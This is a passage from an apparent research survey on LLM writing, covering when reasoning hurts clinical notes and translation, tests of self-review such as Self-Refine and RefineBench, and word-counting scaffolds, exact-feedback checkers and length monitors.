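| Global and local plans, no reflection | 87.9 | 85.9 | 86.8 | 83.0 | 86.0 |
| Full cycle | 90.6 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 85.5 | 88.3 |

The full cycle has the best overall score, but the results by length do not strongly support the explanation that a single plan loses its influence over a long text. If that were the reason, alternating should help most with the longest requests, but there the version with only a global plan already had 17 of the 19.5 points that the full cycle gained over Qwen3-8B. The full cycle's largest advantage over a single plan, 7.3 points, was on texts under 500 words. Much of the gain on long texts may come from training on long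 examples, regardless of the form of reasoning. Between 500 and 4,000 words, Qwen3-8B was slightly better before the training than after it.

### Clinical notes

Reasoning can make the text worse when a writing task supplies nearly all the content and organization. In *When Reasoning Hurts*, Faisal (2026) had models turn doctor-patient conversations into SOAP notes, which always have the same four sections: what the patient reports, what the doctor observes, the assessment and the plan. Faisal prompted the models to be concise and to use only facts from the conversation.

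Faisal turned reasoning on and off in three models and scored 326 notes per setting by their similarity to reference notes, averaged over seven measures. All three models scored lower with reasoning on. GPT-5.4 fell from the highest of the three scores, 0.515, to the lowest, 0.454. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 0.506 to 0.500 and the small Gemma-4-E4B from 0.498 to 0.494.

Similarity measures can penalize a good note for its wording, but two LLM judges also gave GPT-5.4 lower scores. On a five-point scale, its average fell from 4.10 to 3.28 with one judge and from 4.70 to 3.62 with the other. Both judges' scores for the other two models barely changed.

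The size of the drop depends on how the notes are weighted. Faisal gives equal weight to three sources of conversations, which contributed 250, 66 and 10 notes. Scores for the ten notes from the smallest source fell the most, from 4.10 to 2.50 with the first judge. If every note counts equally, that judge's average score drops by about 0.4 points instead of 0.8.

Faisal suggests that faithful compression matters more than deliberation in this task. But this does not explain why only GPT-5.4 scored much worse with reasoning. Its scores with reasoning had a far wider margin of error than any other model's, which suggests that some notes were very poor and others unaffected. A technical fault such as incomplete output could produce the same pattern. Showing GPT-5.4 one example note from the same source reduced the loss from 0.061 to 0.043.

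### Translation

A translator also starts with the full content. *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) compares translations from English into nine languages that four models produced with and without reasoning, using an automatic measure of quality.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 80.4 | 80.1 |
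| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Command A Reasoning | 78.3 | 77.3 |

Reasoning lowered the score in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and language, all except Claude's translation into Farsi. Rajaee and colleagues treat half a point as a difference that people notice, so Claude's average loss was probably too small to notice, while DeepSeek-R1's was large.

Slator's *Study Finds Generic Reasoning Can Hurt AI Translation* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only entrant with reasoning turned on, ranked first for most language pairs in a 2025 translation competition. The competition did not test it with reasoning off, so its rank does not show that reasoning helped.

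The models reasoned about translations much as they reasoned about writing in R2-Write. They split the source into segments, translated each in order and rarely went back. Rajaee and colleagues counted the words "Wait" and "Alternatively" as signs that a model was considering another option. Command A Reasoning averaged 1.56 of these per text and the other three models about 0.1 or fewer. Better reasoning from another model did not reliably help, as Claude's reasoning improved DeepSeek-R1's translations but not those of Command A Reasoning.

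The researchers then tried reasoning that follows the steps of a careful translator. They prompted Command A Translate, a translation model, to draft a translation, correct its meaning, improve its fluency and produce a final version. Fewer than 10% of 320,000 documents improved substantially across these steps, because the model usually translated well the first time.

They kept the 28,000 documents that did improve, turned the steps into reasoning and used them to train Command A Reasoning, whose score rose from 77.3 to 82.0. Training on the same final translations without reasoning raised it to 81.5, and pairing them with ordinary reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 81.6. The good translations accounted for 4.2 points of the gain, and the task-specific steps added about half a point.

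## Tests of self-review

When models reason before writing, they plan a lot but rarely check their work. Self-review makes checking a separate step. To improve the text, the model has to find a fault, work out a fix and make it without damaging the rest. If a test only compares scores before and after review, researchers can't tell which of these steps failed. Some have therefore given the model the criticism, or the standards to base it on.

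### The Self-Refine loop

The best-known version of the method comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. One model does all the work, with a different prompt for each step:

1. **Draft.** The model receives the request and a few worked examples, and writes a first version.
2. **Feedback.** The model receives the request and its draft, and criticizes the draft. Examples in the prompt show it how to point to particular phrases and name an action that would improve them.
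3. **Revision.** The model writes a new version. Its prompt contains every earlier version and the criticism of each, so that it can avoid repeating mistakes.
4. **Stopping.** Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model signals in its feedback that the text needs no more work, or until it reaches a limit. The limit in these tests was four rounds.

In one example, a user mentions an interest in playing table tennis, and the model drafts a reply saying that it is a great way to socialize and stay active. In its feedback, the model notes that the draft contains no information about table tennis and shows no understanding of what the user needs. The revised reply mentions quick reflexes and hand-eye coordination, and asks whether the user has played before. The model identified the faults in its feedback but worked out how to fix them only while revising.

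### Results from 2023

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT (a later GPT-3.5 model) and GPT-4. Scores rose by about 20 points on average. Four tasks involved writing short texts. The other three were speeding up code, making code more readable and solving school mathematics problems.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
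| Rewriting a text with the opposite sentiment | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Inventing an acronym | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Writing a text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Average gain over all seven tasks | 13.5 | 17.7 | 25.0 |

The scores in the first three rows are vote shares from comparisons of the first draft with the revised text. Human readers judged a sample, and GPT-4 was used as a proxy for human judges. For conversation the two shares add up to 100, so GPT-4's revised replies won about three comparisons in four. That is a clear preference, but the 49-point "gain" is the difference between the two shares, which is twice the revised replies' margin above 50%.

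The loop barely changed the mathematics scores. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT from 74.8% to 75.0%. The loop failed at its first step, which was finding the errors. ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good for 94% of its solutions, although about a quarter of all its solutions were wrong.

Self-Refine did worse in later tests on long texts. Its texts scored below single-pass texts in both the CogWriter tests and Song's comparison.

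### A clearer first request

On the last writing task in the table, GPT-4's first drafts included only 15% of the required concepts, while those of the weaker GPT-3.5 included 28%. This is probably because the request was unclear.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) noted that the original prompt did not clearly tell the model to include all the concepts, whereas the feedback step asked it to look for missing ones. When they repeated the original method with a newer version of ChatGPT, review raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. They then added a sentence to the first prompt asking for a paragraph that included all the concepts, and a single call scored 81.8. Reviewing these better drafts lowered the score to 75.1 and took seven calls instead of one.

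Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found similar problems across research published up to May 2024. In some Self-Refine tasks, the worked examples for the first draft did not match the task, for instance because their target labels were wrong, while the examples for revision were correct. Other studies used the right answers to decide when to stop revising. Kamoi and colleagues call a test fair only if, as far as possible, the first draft gets the best available prompt and any information the reviewer will have. They found no fair test in which models improved their answers to general tasks through their own prompted feedback, except on tasks where checking is much easier than answering.

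The same criticism applies to the writing pipelines whose prompts contain advice that the single pass never received.

### Finding errors in reasoning

Huang and colleagues mainly studied questions with a right answer. They asked models to answer, review the answer, and answer again. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, perhaps because the wrong options were also plausible and being asked to review its answer pushed the model towards one of them.

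Scores rose instead when the researchers used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. GPT-4 reached 97.5% on GSM8K, and GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Stopping this way can only raise a score, but the gains show that the models could sometimes reach the right answer on another attempt, and that their scores had fallen without this help because they could not tell which answers to leave alone.

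Later work suggests that models have some ability to correct errors in their reasoning. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' reasoning and let them continue. A range of open models, including some without special training in long reasoning, often corrected the errors. A planted error may be easier for a model to notice than its own error, which comes from something it found likely.

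### Why writing may differ

Self-review may work better on writing than on mathematics, partly because some faults in a text are easier to recognize. Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning, and point out that models can judge fairly well whether a response is inappropriate and so may be able to correct its style or safety.

Checking a text can be easier than writing it, because a reviewer can often split the text into small questions. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of a request to name politicians born in New York. Listing them from memory is hard, but a model can check each name separately. Similarly, checking whether the week 15 entry in Sophia's diary includes the farmers' market is much easier than writing the diary. This may be why CogWriter gained most from the step that checked each week's plan separately.

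Writing also has many acceptable outcomes, so a model can change a good paragraph into another good one, whereas changing a correct answer in mathematics can only make it worse. Madaan and colleagues suggest that the concept-writing task gained so much partly because each revision let the model explore more of the possible texts.

These arguments apply best to explicit requirements and are weaker for literary quality, which is harder to divide into yes-or-no questions. A model reviewing its own story also does much the same task as the LLM judges that often disagreed with human experts about creative texts.

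### Reviewing with and without a checklist

*RefineBench* is a larger test of self-review, with 1,000 problems and a checklist of about ten criteria for each. Nearly half the problems are mathematics or statistics, and the rest include essay questions from the California bar exam and humanities essays from Korean university entrance tests. A model writes an answer and can then revise it up to four times. In self-review, the model receives only an instruction to keep refining or to stop if nothing is left to improve. In guided revision, the prompt lists the criteria that the last version missed. GPT-4.1 marks the answers, and its marks matched human judgments 90% of the time.

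The first three columns of numbers give the percentage of answers that met every criterion. The last two give the average percentage of criteria met.

| Model | All criteria, first answer | All criteria, after self-review | All criteria, after guided revision | Criteria met, first answer | Criteria met, after self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 | 17.9 | 11.5 |
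| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 | 35.0 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 6.9 | 70.5 | 46.6 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 | 44.8 | 34.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 | 67.9 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 | 53.4 | 58.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 | 72.5 | 71.4 |

Self-review hardly changed how many answers met every criterion, but it lowered the average share of criteria met, especially for weaker models. Llama-3.1-8B's share fell by more than a third from its first answers. By the break-even calculation, stronger models would have lost more if every model reviewed equally well, so the weaker models must also have been worse reviewers.

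GPT-5 improved the most on the share of criteria met, but this may be because its second attempts completed unfinished answers, not because it criticized its work better. Its first answers met every criterion more often than GPT-4.1's, yet met a much smaller share of the criteria overall. That would happen if GPT-5 sometimes reached the test's limit of 10,000 tokens before finishing.

DeepSeek-R1 lost the most. It produced about 70% fewer reasoning tokens in the second round than in the first, and by the third round it mostly confirmed its previous answer instead of looking for new approaches.

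The models mainly lacked information about what a good answer should contain. In the test mentioned earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-70B gained about 44 points from the checklist alone, with a prompt that did not identify the criteria they had missed. Guided revision, which did identify them, added another 18.9 points for Gemini and 21.5 for Llama.

A checklist based on a reference answer can reveal part of the solution to a mathematics problem, so these gains overstate the benefit of an ordinary list of standards. For writing, the equivalent might be an editor's brief on what the piece must achieve. A developer could put such a brief in the first prompt, though RefineBench did not test that.

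The effect of self-review also varied by subject. On the law questions, it raised the share of answers that met every criterion by 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In science and mathematics, changes ranged from −1.2 to +2.5 points for the leading models. This is consistent with self-review working better on essays, but it gave GPT-5 poor results in law and better ones in mathematics and statistics.

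### Proposing a remedy and carrying it out

Once a model has found a fault, specific advice can help it revise better than generic advice. Madaan and colleagues compared specific feedback with generic feedback, such as "improve the efficiency of the code", and with rewriting without feedback. When changing a text's sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. The type of feedback made less difference when writing acronyms, where GPT-3.5 scored 56.4, 54.0 and 48.0, compared with 41.6 for its first drafts. Nearly half of the gain on acronyms therefore came from rewriting without feedback.

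*FinLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's own feedback with feedback from another model. Its 1,008 questions require comparing two companies' financial reports. A model must answer in numbered statements and support them with evidence from the reports, financial concepts and working Python code for any calculations. The benchmark counts as long-form question answering, but its reference answers average only 52 words. GPT-4o scores each answer from 3 to 15 for accuracy, correct numbers and support from the reports.

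In the review loop, a program runs the code in the answer and gives the results to the model. The model then criticizes its answer and suggests improvements, and the cycle repeats until it has no more corrections or reaches a limit. For three small models, the researchers also tried feedback from another model:

| Model that answers | Single pass | Own feedback | Outside feedback | Source of outside feedback |
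|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | Fino1-8B |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 | Llama-3.3-70B |

All three small models got worse with their own feedback. The scores of the six larger models in the study, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, changed very little, by 0.2 points at most.

The numbers for the 1B model are probably mislabelled. The single-pass row matches the study's main results for a different method, in which the model answers first and adds the evidence later. The row for the model's own feedback matches the main results for a single pass. In those main results, the 1B model scored 4.5 in a single pass and 3.8 after its own feedback. By those scores, outside feedback (4.4) did less harm than the model's own feedback but did not improve on a single pass.

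The 3B model could improve its answers when given better advice, so its weak point was producing the criticism. The 1B model did not benefit even from good advice, so it was also weak at applying criticism. Fino1-8B is the same size as the 8B model it advised but has extra training on financial material, which suggests that a reviewer's knowledge of the subject can matter as much as its size. However, the 8B model's final gain over a single pass was only 0.2 points.

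Running the code had a clearer benefit. With each model's own feedback, the share of code that worked rose from 14.1% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 26.3% to 29.8% for GPT-4o. Running the code produced error messages, so the models did not have to find these faults themselves.

RefineBench also shows that models differ widely in how well they act on criticism. After guided revision, Claude Opus 4.1 met every criterion in 98.4% of its answers and Llama-3.1-8B in only 30.1%. The large models were good at correcting faults listed for them but poor at finding faults themselves, while small models struggled with both. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found wide gaps between models, even when a program supplied complete and correct feedback.

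### Polishing the same text ten times

In Madaan and colleagues' concept-writing task, each round of self-review improved the writing by less than the one before. The average score over three models rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round, 46.7 after two and 49.7 after three. Progress was less steady for acronyms, where a revision could improve one quality and weaken another. In that task, the model gave each version numerical scores, which the researchers used to select an output.

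Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, followed the process for longer. They had GPT-5.5, with its reasoning turned off, revise 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine learning conference ten times each. In each round, the model saw only the title and the latest version. They told it to improve the writing, preserve the technical content and leave already optimal sentences unchanged.

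The researchers measured the change in each round as the smallest number of edits that turns one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version. At the default setting, which includes some randomness in the choice of tokens, the average change closely followed the curve

$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t} + 0.007,$$

where $t = 0$ is the first revision. The first revision changed roughly 6% of the text. After that, the part of the change above a floor of 0.7% shrank by about 60% each round. With the randomness turned off, every abstract reached a point where a revision returned exactly the same text, on average after 2.6 rounds.

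Text can stop changing without being good, so the researchers tested quality by having Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, the first revision and the tenth for ten of the abstracts. It chose the tenth in every case and found no loss of meaning. On average, it scored the three versions 3.9, 4.2 and 5.0 out of 5 for conciseness, and 3.5, 4.1 and 5.0 for scientific style.

These scores are hard to reconcile with the edits, because most of the rewriting happened in the first round but the judge gave more credit for the next nine rounds, in which the text barely changed. A bias towards the last version shown, or towards whichever text seemed most polished, could also produce these scores. No people rated the abstracts.

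Each abstract settled into its own stable form, but the researchers did not measure whether polishing made the 50 abstracts more alike. One reason to suspect that polishing has this effect is that *Reflection or Re-Generation?* found a flatter distribution of answers after revision on subjective tasks. A loss of variety would matter more in fiction than in abstracts, which already share a format and a style.

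The instruction to leave good sentences alone may also be one reason the abstracts quickly stopped changing. If a prompt requires improvements every time, a model might keep changing the text, as RefineBench's weaker models did when their revisions no longer met criteria that earlier drafts had met.

### Separate reviewers

A model may overlook its own mistakes, so some pipelines have another copy of it or a different model do the review. Huang and colleagues tested one form of this, in which three copies of ChatGPT answered the GSM8K questions and then criticized one another's answers. After two rounds of debate, which took nine responses per question, they were right 83.0% of the time. Choosing the most common of nine independent answers was right 88.2% of the time. Debate did better than a single answer, which was right 76.7% of the time, but the improvement seems to have come from the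 extra attempts rather than the criticism.

Stories can't be put to a majority vote in this way, so extra drafts help only if a judge can pick the best one.

No published test appears to isolate the effect of a separate reviewer on fiction. The closest evidence is Re3's editing step, which did not significantly affect story quality. But that step used GPT-3 and checked only facts about the characters, so it is weak evidence of how well a strong model could critique plot or dialogue. A useful experiment would keep the writer and token budget fixed, compare review by the same model with review by a different one, and have readers choose between the stories blind. It should also include a version where the writer revises without criticism, since rewriting alone accounted for nearly half of the gain on acronyms.

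## Tests of progress monitoring and exact feedback

Self-review often fails because the model does not find its own faults. Ordinary code can detect some faults without error, for example by counting the words in a diary entry or searching it for "farmers' market". In progress monitoring, either the model keeps such a count itself, in visible text, or a program measures the text and gives the model the result.

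### How well models know their own length

Models are poor at counting words. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, asked 11 models for the length of single sentences of one to ten words. The models were almost always right for one or two words, but less than 20% of the time for ten. The test probably understates their ability, because it used the word "tokens", which some models may have taken to mean pieces of words.

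Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, tested longer texts. Three small models wrote 1,000 summaries of 100 to 400 tokens, then estimated the length of each one. Their estimation errors grew steadily as the summaries got longer, and correlated with their errors in writing to a target length. Llama-3.1-8B estimated length in words much better than in tokens. It missed targets set in words by 33 words on average, and targets set in tokens by 109 tokens.

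### Numbering every word

Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025), in *Plan-and-Write*, tried to solve this with a prompt that makes the model count in the open. The model works in two steps within one response:

1. It writes the text as a numbered list with one word per line, until the number reaches the target.
2. It rewrites the same words as a paragraph, and a program keeps only that paragraph.

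The model never has to estimate a total. It only has to write the number that follows the previous one, which is easy.

The researchers asked six models to summarize Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders in 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 words. They compared the numbering prompt with two plain instructions and with a second structured prompt, which asked for an outline, a draft and a careful count. Five attempts at each combination of model, length and prompt gave 960 texts. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the target length.

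| Model | Better of the two plain prompts | Numbered words | Outline, draft and count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13.0 | 29.7 | 12.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.1 | 22.5 | 31.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.6 | 15.9 | 19.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.1 | 8.8 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Mistral Large | 32.8 | 34.9 | 40.2 |

One of the structured prompts beat both plain ones for four of the six models. Numbering alone beat them for three, but it more than doubled the error of Claude 3 Haiku. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved by much, and the gains of 1 or 2 points for Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could easily be due to chance. Llama 3.1 70B was already so accurate that the scaffold could hardly improve it.

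Numbering every word takes roughly four times as many tokens as writing the text alone, because each word needs a number, a line break and a second appearance in the paragraph. Sophia's diary of 10,400 words would need more than 40,000 tokens, but GPT-4.1 can write at most 32,768 in one response. A developer could instead number each week's 200 words in a separate call.

A model may also skip the counting. In an extra test with Qwen 2.5 7B, the structured prompt used only 132 more tokens per text than the plain one. The average target was about 1,100 words, so a full numbered list would have added thousands of tokens. The structured prompt did not make that model more accurate.

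Akinfaderin and colleagues give conflicting accounts of accuracy at longer target lengths. They report in their results that most models were more accurate from 500 words upward, but they list as a limitation that accuracy tended to fall beyond 500 words with every prompt. The table averages all eight lengths together, so it doesn't show which account is right.

For stories about a boy who finds a magical book, five of the six models came closer to the requested word count with the plain prompt than with the structured one. One model's average error rose from 20% to 84% with the structured prompt. That prompt asked for an outline and a story developed in proportion, but did not ask the model to number its words. The result is therefore evidence that an outline does not help a model hit a word count, but it doesn't show whether numbering words would work for stories.

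### Counting down

Xie and Lee have the model count down within the text. Before each word it writes a marker with the number of words still to come, and after the last word it writes a zero and stops. A program then deletes the markers, which avoids the rewriting step, where a model can lose or add words.

On open-ended texts of up to 1,000 words, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 94.2% of the time with the countdown and 1.9% of the time without it. It did less well on 175 more varied requests, such as questions about reasoning or code, where exact hits rose from 9.7% to 74.9%. (The paper's abstract gives a figure above 95% for this test, which its table of results does not support.)

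On those requests, the judge's score for GPT-4.1's answers fell from 4.84 to 4.06 out of 10 with the countdown. Writing a marker before every word may leave the model less free to shape its sentences. When GPT-4.1 wrote an ordinary draft and then a countdown version in the same response, the score rose to 5.33, while exact hits fell only to 66.9%. The three Qwen3 models, however, scored higher with the countdown than without it.

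The countdown also made some failures much worse. Qwen3-8B hit the exact length in 40.6% of its answers, up from 2.3%, but its average error grew from 23 words to 464, which suggests that a few answers ran far past the target. In a separate test with targets of up to 8,192 words, GPT-4o mini's length score fell to 0.3 out of 100 at the longest target because the model stopped too early.

### A counter outside the model

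Xiao and colleagues used a program that pauses the model at the end of each sentence, counts the length so far, inserts it in a short note, and lets the model continue. The prompt explains what the notes mean, and the model decides how to use them.

With this counter, Qwen3-8B's summaries of government reports missed their word targets by 21 words on average instead of 61. The share within ten words of the target rose from 6% to 48%, and the judge's quality score barely changed (4.95 to 4.93 out of 5). The smaller Qwen3-4B's length accuracy improved less, and its quality fell slightly more. Placing the notes between sentences seems to matter, since an earlier method that inserts counts inside sentences lowered the quality score of Llama-3.1-8B's summaries from 4.8 to 3.5 in the researchers' reimplementation.

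The counter worked less well when models had to answer a question within a strict length. Xiao and colleagues found that the models sometimes reached the target length but neglected the quality of the answer, so they trained the models on examples to correct this.

### Nineteen models with a perfect checker

A program can also check a finished draft and send it back. CogWriter's length revision works on this principle, although its texts still fell short on average. A failure like that could come from poor feedback or from a model that cannot act on good feedback. Jiang and colleagues removed the first possibility. In their test, a program reports every remaining fault, and the same program decides whether the text has succeeded:

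1. The model writes a draft.
2. The program checks it, and the task ends if the draft meets every requirement.
3. Otherwise the program lists all the violations. For length, it gives the current count, the target, the number of words to add or delete, and any required phrases that are missing.
4. The model writes a new version with the earlier drafts and reports still in its context. It has at most eight revisions.

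The researchers gave 19 models 480 cases in each of three families. The length cases required an exact word count between 10 and 500 and a few given words or phrases. The lexical cases required certain words, sometimes at a set position or at the end of a sentence. The compositional cases fixed the number of sentences and either banned some words or limited the length of each sentence. Each case had a human-written text that met its requirements, so none was impossible.

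The table gives the percentage of cases that seven of the models solved within eight revisions:

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
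| Qwen3 8B | 9.6 | 35.4 | 69.4 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

Model size alone does not predict success. Llama 3.1 8B beat the 70B version on average, though not on length, and did far better than Qwen3 32B. The researchers had turned off thinking mode for the Qwen3 models in the table, which may have made them less successful.

The strongest models also needed the checker. Only 5.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's first drafts met all the requirements of a length case. It had solved 32.4% of the cases after one revision, 63.0% after two and 96.0% after four. If its nine drafts had been independent attempts with the same 5.2% average chance of success, it would have solved at most 38% of the cases, so extra attempts alone cannot explain the rise. In the compositional family, 96.5% of its first drafts succeeded, which left little room for the checker to help.

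These results fit the prediction that exact checks stay useful to strong models as long as those models fail them. However, the standard was stricter than most writing requires, since a 201-word text failed when the target was 200 words.

### One correction by hand

Suppose the entry for week 31 of Sophia's diary should have 200 words and has 160. Let $d_t$ be the error after $t$ revisions, meaning the current count minus the target, and let $a_t$ be the change in word count that the next revision makes. The new error is

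$$d_{t+1} = d_t + a_t.$$

A perfect correction has $a_t = -d_t$. Here $d_0 = 160 - 200 = -40$, so the program tells the model to add 40 words. If the model adds only 25, the entry has 185 words and the error is $-40 + 25 = -15$. The program then tells the model to add 15 more. If it adds 22, the entry has 207 words and the error is $+7$, so the program tells it to delete 7. If the model returns the same text, the error stays at $+7$ and the program repeats its last report.

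The program measures the text correctly every time, but the model still has to count out exactly the right number of words to add or remove, which may be why exact feedback is not enough for a model that counts badly.

Jiang and colleagues measured this response. They used the same drafts throughout and varied only the target, so that the program asked for changes of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words in either direction. For each model they plotted the typical change against the requested one, which they call a response curve. They drew the curves from 24 texts and found closely matching patterns on 48 new ones.

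The models erred in different ways. Qwen3 32B could delete too much and add too little. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything from deleting 10 words to adding 20. Larger Qwen3 models were not consistently closer to a perfect correction than smaller ones. Gemma 2 9B followed the requests fairly closely but solved only 29.6% of the length cases, so responding roughly correctly to each report does not guarantee that a model reaches the exact length.

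### The same draft in different hands

To test whether models fail because they start from worse drafts, Jiang and colleagues had models revise identical drafts for 240 length cases. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, Llama solved 76.2% of the cases, Gemma 2 9B 33.8%, Qwen3 14B 17.1% and GLM-4 9B 12.9%. Starting from GLM's drafts, Llama solved 85.4% and GLM itself 8.3%. Llama did at least as well with other models' drafts as with its own, so the gaps between models came mostly from how well they revised.

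A developer could therefore have one model write the text and another, chosen for its ability to follow exact instructions, make the corrections. The test did not measure whether the second model would preserve the first one's style.

### Drafts that come back

When models fail, they often repeat an earlier draft exactly. At least two drafts were identical in 84.8% of failed attempts in the length family, 78.7% in the lexical family and 90.2% in the compositional family. More than half of the failed length attempts ended with the same text three times in a row.

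Among length cases still unsolved after four revisions, those with more repeated drafts were much less likely to succeed later, even after the researchers adjusted for how far the text was from its target. The researchers continued 144 failed attempts for up to 32 revisions, and only 12 succeeded, 10 of them by Llama 3.1 8B.

Old drafts in the context might cause a model to repeat the same text. When the researchers deleted the history and kept only the task, the current draft and the latest report, Llama 3.1 8B was 42 points more likely to write something new in its next length revision. Its final success rate on these difficult cases rose only from 10.8% to 21.7%, which was not statistically significant under a stricter test. GLM-4 9B's success rate rose from 3.3% to 8.3%. On some of the lexical and compositional tasks, deleting the history made a new text less likely.

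A program can detect an identical draft as easily as it can count words. When it finds one, the low success after 32 revisions suggests that the pipeline should stop asking the same model to revise, and the test with identical drafts suggests that it should give the text to a better reviser.

### Keeping a very long text on track

The length cases above had at most 500 words. VOLTBench, the May 2026 benchmark by He and colleagues, has prompts for texts of 5 to 500 sections, or up to about 100,000 words. Each model answers every prompt five times, and its length volatility is the standard deviation of the five lengths divided by their average.

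A model can write texts of consistent length that are all too short. When asked for 100 story chapters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied by only 1.9% in length, but its texts averaged 176 words. LongWriter-8B wrote far more, but its length varied by 45.4%, so a developer could not predict the length of its next text.

The remedy, GLoBo, is the intervention in token choice that kept Qwen2.5-7B writing in the earlier example. It monitors progress during generation. Once a section reaches its target length, the program waits for the end of a sentence or paragraph, then steers the model to the next title. If the model continues the section for about 100 more tokens, the program inserts the title anyway. It also blocks polite closing phrases such as "I hope these sections are helpful."

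These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B with the monitor, using an LLM judge for quality:

| Sections requested | Words requested | Words written | Sections written | Quality score, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,504 | 5 | 96.7 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2,478 | 10 | 96.4 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 8,056 | 45 | 90.2 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 15,651 | 88 | 86.7 |
| 200 | 40,000 | over 31,000 | 147 | 87.0 |
| 500 | 100,000 | nearly 60,000 | 327 | 82.0 |

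The monitor made short texts too long and long texts too short, but nothing else in the comparison came close at the largest sizes. With a target of 500 sections, GPT-4o mini stopped after about 19. The monitor prevents early endings, so the missing sections must have another cause, perhaps a limit on output length.

He and colleagues report 148% more words and 69% less volatility than the base model. Those figures match the comparison with LongWriter-8B. Compared with Qwen2.5-7B without the monitor, the average text for 100 sections was 35 times as long, but volatility fell only from 17.0% to 14.0%, because Qwen2.5-7B kept stopping early and its lengths were therefore already fairly consistent.

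Three people also rated 100 long texts without knowing which system wrote them. The monitor raised Qwen's average score for coherence from 7.0 to 8.2 out of 10 and for fluency from 7.4 to 8.6. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher for coherence, at 8.7, without a monitor. Much of Qwen's gain probably came from preventing repetition. The monitor cut the share of repeated four-word sequences in its texts from 69% to 3%.

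### What a program cannot check

A monitor that counts words and sections would accept a diary with 200 words in every entry, even if Sophia's husband had his birthday twice. Jiang and colleagues checked for required phrases to stop models from deleting content to reach a target, but they did not measure whether the revised text kept its meaning or read well. Their tasks included no subjective goals.

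A program can check some parts of a plot. For a detective novel, a developer could list the clues that must appear before the detective names the murderer, and the program could search for each one. It could find the word "letter" in chapter three, but it could not determine whether a reader would see why the letter matters or whether the clue gives the ending away. Similarly, code can confirm that an essay has a paragraph for each objection, but not whether the replies are good.

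A language model can answer such questions, but its feedback is not exact. LLM judges can reliably recognize a required event in a diary entry, but they often disagree with experts about which of two creative texts is better. A pipeline that revised a chapter until such a judge approved it would often correct faults that readers do not see, and it could stop before fixing the faults they do see.

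## Comparisons across models of different capability

Most tests of writing scaffolds use one model or a few similar ones, so they can't show how the gain changes with capability. The main exception is CogWriter, a pipeline that Wan and colleagues ran on four backbone models. Larger comparisons test the same predictions on other tasks, such as answering questions with web searches, but not on writing.

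### CogWriter on four backbone models

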